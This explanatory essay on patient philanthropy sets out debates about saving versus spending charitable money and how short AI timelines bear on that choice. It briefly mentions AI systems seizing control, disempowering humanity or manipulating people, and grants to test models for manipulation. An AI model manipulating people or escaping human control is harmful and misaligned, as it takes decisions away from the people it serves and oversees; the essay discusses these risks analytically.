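Gwern, a writer who has argued with Trammell about long-lived charities, is skeptical that any legal structure can protect money for centuries. Founders of temples, monasteries and waqfs, the permanent charitable endowments of the Islamic world, wanted them to last forever, but many failed. Gwern adds that large fortunes attract attempts to take them. The Catholic Church owned roughly a quarter of England before the state seized much of its property.

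Trammell replied that many of these failures had a common cause. Suppose that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a conquest that would wipe out every waqf in a region. A waqf there then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had split it into a billion tiny waqfs, a single conquest would have destroyed them all, and someone counting the failures might conclude that the chance of survival was less than one in a billion.

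Gwern answered that real waqfs had separate managers and property, and that shared causes make the failure rate less certain but don't change it. Trammell is right that a thousand failures in one conquest are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, a fund would have a 61% chance of lasting a century. But Trammell's example shows only that the historical record is compatible with a risk that low.

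They also disagree about whether the risk grows with the size of the fund. A steady 0.5% risk only reduces an expected return of 5.2% to about 4.7%, so waiting can still be worthwhile. If the risk rises as the fund grows, further growth will eventually not be worth the danger, and the managers should spend before then. Gwern's argument is therefore stronger against a fund that accumulates without limit than against a modest reserve.

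Trammell thinks there have been too few modern attempts at very long-term trusts to support firm conclusions. Franklin's bequests partly succeeded. Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts meant to grow for 500 years or more, but Pennsylvania's courts rejected the plan as unreasonable and ordered the trusts to pay out their income. Money can also shrink without seizure or scandal. Gwern gives the example of Wellington Burt's private estate, which fell from the equivalent of about $400 million to about $100 million over almost a century of American economic growth.

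Bouchard argues that a hundred-year plan will be out of date by the time it is carried out, and that a fund with no specific plan has no reason to exist, because society's general pool of capital can do the same job. Jason prefers to give future managers discretion, so that they can spend early if they see danger coming in the next ten or twenty years. The Patient Philanthropy Fund also relies on its committee's discretion, which makes it less likely to follow an obsolete plan but gives later members more room to depart from the founders' aims.

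### The FTX money

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, removing a major source of effective altruist funding. FTX's Future Fund, which supported longtermist projects, had committed about $160 million in its first several months. One forum commenter later wrote that Trammell's views had held up very well, and that if people had listened to him, they might have put much of the FTX money aside.

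Saving would have helped only if the money was out of reach when FTX failed. Any money still held by the company would have been lost, and the bankruptcy estate also tried to recover past donations from charities. Effective Ventures, which ran several effective altruist organizations, agreed to repay about $27 million. A reserve from donors unconnected to FTX would have been safer. This fits Cook's view that saving makes more sense if large funders' money is less secure than it seems.

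The Patient Philanthropy Fund was such a reserve, but it was far too small to replace the Future Fund's grants. It made no large grant in response to the sharp fall in funding for its own causes, and Founders Pledge said in 2024 that no need or opportunity since the fund's launch had called for one. This suggests that the fund will need to be much larger before it can insure against such losses.

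Another commenter objected that charities that hold on to donations without telling their donors may anger them, since the donors could have invested the money themselves. A defender of long-term investing agreed that a charity would betray its donors' trust if it raised money for this year's work while planning to invest it for decades. This is a reason to keep money meant for later giving in a separate fund, where donors agree to the wait before they give.

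## Whether transformative AI makes saved money worthless or more valuable

Patient philanthropy relies on compound growth, and transformative AI may arrive before savings have grown much. At 5.2% a year after inflation, $1 grows to only $1.66 in ten years. A donor who expects transformative AI within a decade needs another reason to wait, such as very high returns from AI companies or unusually good ways to spend money while AI is changing the world.

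Tristan Cook wants effective altruists to spend more now, mainly because of Cook's AI timelines, meaning estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Cook expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work) to arrive this century, and would almost certainly want them to spend less now if Cook thought that was less likely than not.

Others in the debate consider much shorter periods. At an Asterisk event in July 2026, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, considered what donors should do if AI companies' leaders are right that a world of abundance is ten or twenty years away. In the August 2026 newsletter *AI #181*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive by 2029. By one count he cites, 19 of the 24 things that the AI 2027 scenario predicted for 2026 had already happened, though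 with less practical effect than one might have expected. On the shortest of these timelines, transformative AI could arrive while the Patient Philanthropy Fund is still part of Founders Pledge.

### What money would buy in different futures

In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (February 2025), ScienceMon, a biologist who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, asked forum readers whether to give faster because of AI. ScienceMon reasoned that the money would do more good in global health now, because if superintelligence went horribly, nobody would be around to give or receive help in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need help very badly.

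Cook replied that human extinction or disempowerment was the most likely result of AGI. Saved money is worthless if everyone is dead, and probably close to worthless if humans have lost control of events. Cook also doubted that money would matter in many of the good outcomes. A superintelligence might carry out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and nobody knows how it would treat private fortunes.

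Reich similarly argues that donors who expect AI to meet everyone's material needs soon should spend much faster, because fewer causes will then need charity. But abundance for people may not help animals. Caleb Maresca, another participant in ScienceMon's thread, expects that animal welfare could still need money after AGI.

Maresca also described a future in which savings become more valuable. If AI replaces almost all human labor, skills will lose their value while returns on capital rise. Someone's wealth after AGI would then depend mostly on their wealth before it, and billions of people might have neither work nor savings. A donor who had saved would have more money to give, and more people would need it. This is the clearest case for waiting, but Jackson Wagner, a third participant, thinks it stakes everything on a specific and perhaps unlikely future.

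Wagner is more interested in the transition. Unless an AI seizes control within hours or weeks, there will probably be a period when roughly human-level AI is transforming the economy and ordinary people can still influence the outcome. Donors could then try to prevent a war over AI, speed up clinical trials of medicines that AI discovers, or get those medicines to poor countries. They would have more money than today and a better idea of what matters. But everyone else would too, and the best causes would be less neglected. Wagner leans toward spending early, while the future is easier to change.

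Saving can make sense even if the money would become worthless in most of these futures. Suppose the chance of that is 80%. Waiting breaks even if, in the remaining 20% of cases, each dollar saved does five times as much good as a dollar given today, which might happen if the investment grows tenfold. But this calculation assumes that the 80% is fixed, and a donor who can reduce the chance of catastrophe by spending now has a further reason not to wait.

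### Cook's model of fast and slow programs

In 2022, Cook modeled how AI timelines should affect donors who focus on global health or animal welfare. The model divides their options into "fast" programs, such as pain relief, which do all their good at once, and "slow" programs, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, which keep doing good for years. The donor's money changes over time according to

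dM/dt = rM − x_F − x_S

where M is the money left, r is the investment return, and x_F and x_S are the rates of spending on fast and slow programs. Past spending on slow programs builds up a stock of benefits that gradually wears off. The model then looks for the spending plan that does the most good before AGI arrives, counting each year's benefits in proportion to the chance that AGI has not yet come. It also allows for a one-year warning, after which the donor would spend everything left on fast programs.

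In Cook's first example, investments grow by 5% a year and there is a 50% chance of a warning. Fast programs do five times as much good as slow ones in their first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Those ratios would fit a fast program that does 5 units of good immediately and a slow one that does 1 unit a year for twenty years. The fast program does more good if AGI arrives within five years and cuts off the slow program's benefits.

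Cook assumed, as an example, a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. Moving those dates to 2030 and 2040 raised the optimal spending on fast programs. Cook concluded that donors to these causes should spend somewhat faster than they would if they ignored AI, but warned that the model was fragile and meant only as an illustration.

The model leaves out any attempt to influence how AI develops. Wagner had said that it "almost seems like parody" for a donor who expects AGI soon to rush money into short-term welfare instead of preparing for the change. Cook later agreed that dumping money at the last minute would be a bit silly, but still thought it reasonable to save less and give more each year. In separate work that bears more directly on a longtermist fund, Cook also suggested that AI risk funders should spend faster.

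### MacAskill's case for waiting

Will MacAskill, a founding figure of effective altruism, takes short timelines seriously but thinks large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of progress take years or less. MacAskill also thinks donors should not treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline. He made this case in July 2026 in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson about early-stage research.

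He first argues that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. A tenfold gain over five years would mean a return of about 58% a year. That expectation is reasonable only if AI is important and investors have underestimated it, since a high share price can already reflect a company's good prospects. One reader of a reply to MacAskill wrote more bluntly that anyone who could easily pick such investments should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

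MacAskill also expects money to become easier to use. Charities struggle to grow quickly because they cannot find enough good staff, but AI workers that fully substitute for people would remove that limit. Donors could pay for AI work on pandemic defenses, information security, understanding what happens inside AI systems, or neglected areas of philosophy such as population ethics. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, has reason to want more philosophical research, since he told 80,000 Hours in an earlier interview that he had no clue what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like.

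As AI lowers the price of cognitive work, other prices will change too. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. They also discuss how to keep superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being available only to a small elite.

MacAskill accepts that the case is much weaker for small donors, probably in part because they can give everything to the best existing charities without running out of good options, while someone with billions may not be able to. The Patient Philanthropy Fund is much closer in size to these small donors than to the billionaires for whom MacAskill mainly intends the argument.

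He also worries that donors may need to learn how to give well through real-world trials, one after another. If a program needs three years to show results, a million AI researchers cannot shorten the wait. A donor who holds out for the intelligence explosion might then have plenty of money and labor but too little experience to use them well. The conversation also covers value drift, for which one remedy is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution.

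### Manifund's reply

The grantmaking platform Manifund responded in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. For a donor with $10 billion, that would mean giving $3–5 billion instead of $500 million.

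Manifund mainly argues that other people's giving will grow faster than a donor's investments. Many future donors hold shares in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that they cannot easily sell yet. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year from new donors will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will have fallen from 50% to 1%.

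The investment return makes no difference to this result, because it multiplies both amounts:

(R × $1 billion) ÷ (R × $100 billion) = 1%

The share is 1% whether R is 10 or 100. The donor's share falls only because so many new donors arrive, so Manifund's argument depends on how much the new donors give. At the Asterisk event, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated the charitable assets connected with OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $400 billion. If their owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $40 billion, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Reich noted that rich people have historically given only 1% or 1.5% a year, which would be $6 billion at most. The table applies Manifund's method to each figure.

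| New giving per year, before investment growth | Share of funding that $1 billion becomes |
|---|---|
| $100 billion (Manifund) | 1% |
| $40 billion (Berger) | 2.5% |
| $6 billion (Reich's upper rate) | 17% |

Even on the lowest estimate, the donor's share would be much smaller than the 50% available now. But it would fall by less than these estimates imply, because some of the new money will go to causes the donor does not support. Berger expects historically large increases in funding for AI safety in particular, so crowding is probably most serious there.

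Manifund also assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of funding. For a small donor, this is roughly true if each doubling of total funding adds the same amount of good. If extra money loses its value more slowly than that, the advantage of giving now shrinks quickly. For example, if the total good done rose with the square root of total funding, giving now in Manifund's example would do about 2.6 times as much good as waiting, instead of 50 times. If each dollar did as much good as it does today no matter how much others gave, waiting would do ten times as much good as giving now.

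The share model also gives every year's funding equal importance. If decisions during the intelligence explosion matter more than 50 times as much as this year's decisions, 1% of the later funding is worth more than 50% of today's. MacAskill thinks that period will be unusually important, so Manifund's example doesn't refute him, but it does show that high investment returns alone don't justify waiting.

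### Building charities before the money arrives

MacAskill still sees opportunities worth funding now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best use of money will often be to spend it now on things that let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund replies that this differs little from ordinary giving. A grant made now helps an organization work out what to do and earn people's trust, and helps the donor learn which grants succeed, all of which takes time no matter what AI can do.

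This argument is persuasive because it fits both MacAskill's own worry about real-world learning and the expected surge in AI wealth, which Asterisk warns will arrive faster than anyone can currently absorb it. A charity that starts now could be ready to use large donations in three years, when a new one might still be hiring.

A commenter called Denkenberger gave examples of work with long lead times in response to Carol N's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Researchers have to grow plants under simulated conditions to learn which crops could survive a nuclear winter, and engineers have to build pilot factories. Denkenberger thinks this work should happen well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher close to its arrival.

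Manifund is less convincing on how much donors could usefully spend now. It points to the $20 billion cost of the 2026 American elections and suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting program or buying Hampshire College. These examples show that it is easy to spend a lot of money, but not that an extra dollar would change who wins an election or that the other purchases would do more good than waiting.

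Manifund also dislikes MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could eventually let an aligned AI run their foundation. Manifund fears that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe would amount to letting AI take over, and would rather spend the money while people still have some power.

### Whether donors will still have influence

Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that if AI goes badly, donors will be dead or humanity will already have lost, and if it goes well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He concludes that donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend their money as quickly as they can on making it go well. He accepts that they may hedge across different futures and save for their own needs.

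Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI speeds up the danger. This objection applies most strongly to donors who put money directly into a private AI company. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new cash, though higher demand for its shares may make it easier to raise money later.

Mowshowitz's argument hardly allows for the transition Wagner described, when money can still affect the outcome. If that period lasts several years, donors could save until it begins and spend before it ends. If it lasts a few weeks, Mowshowitz is probably right, because few charities could use a large donation that quickly.

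Carol N traced the disagreement to different views about what matters most. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some futures are vastly better than others, so aiming for the best of them is more valuable than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is only 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 9% of the best possible. Raising the chance of survival to 91% would increase this to 9.1%, while making the average future in which humanity survives 11% as good as the best would increase it to 9.9%.

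On these numbers, an extra percentage point of quality is worth nine times as much as an extra percentage point of survival. A donor who agrees has less reason to spend quickly on preventing extinction, and may find it easier to see how to improve the future once the intelligence explosion is under way. But Wagner, who also thinks the best futures are far better than the typical one, still leans toward spending early. MacAskill's conclusion depends on donors having at least as much influence over the quality of the future during the explosion as they have now, which Mowshowitz denies.

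### How the fund has responded to AI

The Patient Philanthropy Fund does not follow MacAskill's investment advice. Its global index fund includes large listed AI companies along with thousands of others. This protects it if AI shares crash, but its share of charitable funding will shrink if they rise sharply. If the index doubled while AI donors' wealth grew tenfold, the fund's share would fall 250-fold, five times as much as in Manifund's example.

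The fund is not spending quickly either. Its only grant in 2025 was the $5,393 for METR, which went toward tests of what AI systems can do on their own and research on how long a task they can complete. Founders Pledge says its 2025 impact report shows why "a quiet year" is what safeguarding the long-term future looks like.

Founders Pledge has been much more active through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which gave $1.67 million to ten organizations in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report*. In the first half of 2026, the fund directed another $1,164,600 to five projects on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The Founders Pledge community, rather than the fund, provided $200,000 of that money.

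Several of these grants had deadlines. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people, so that the European Union's AI Office would have usable tests before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Another $100,000 went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to build political support for the country's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge, which runs the patient fund, argued that defending these institutions now would cost far less than rebuilding them later, which is a strong argument against waiting.

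Founders Pledge intends the patient fund to stay in reserve while the active one pays for urgent work. But even at its present size, the patient fund could have paid for all five AI projects and had about $2.1 million left. Its managers have evidently not treated this stage of AI development as the time to spend.

Founders Pledge says the fund will make a large grant when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". The fund's published strategy sets no threshold for AI, such as a level of capability or a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. Donors therefore cannot tell whether the committee would spend before such an explosion, as Manifund and Mowshowitz advise, or during it, as MacAskill suggests. The fund could base a threshold on METR's measurements.
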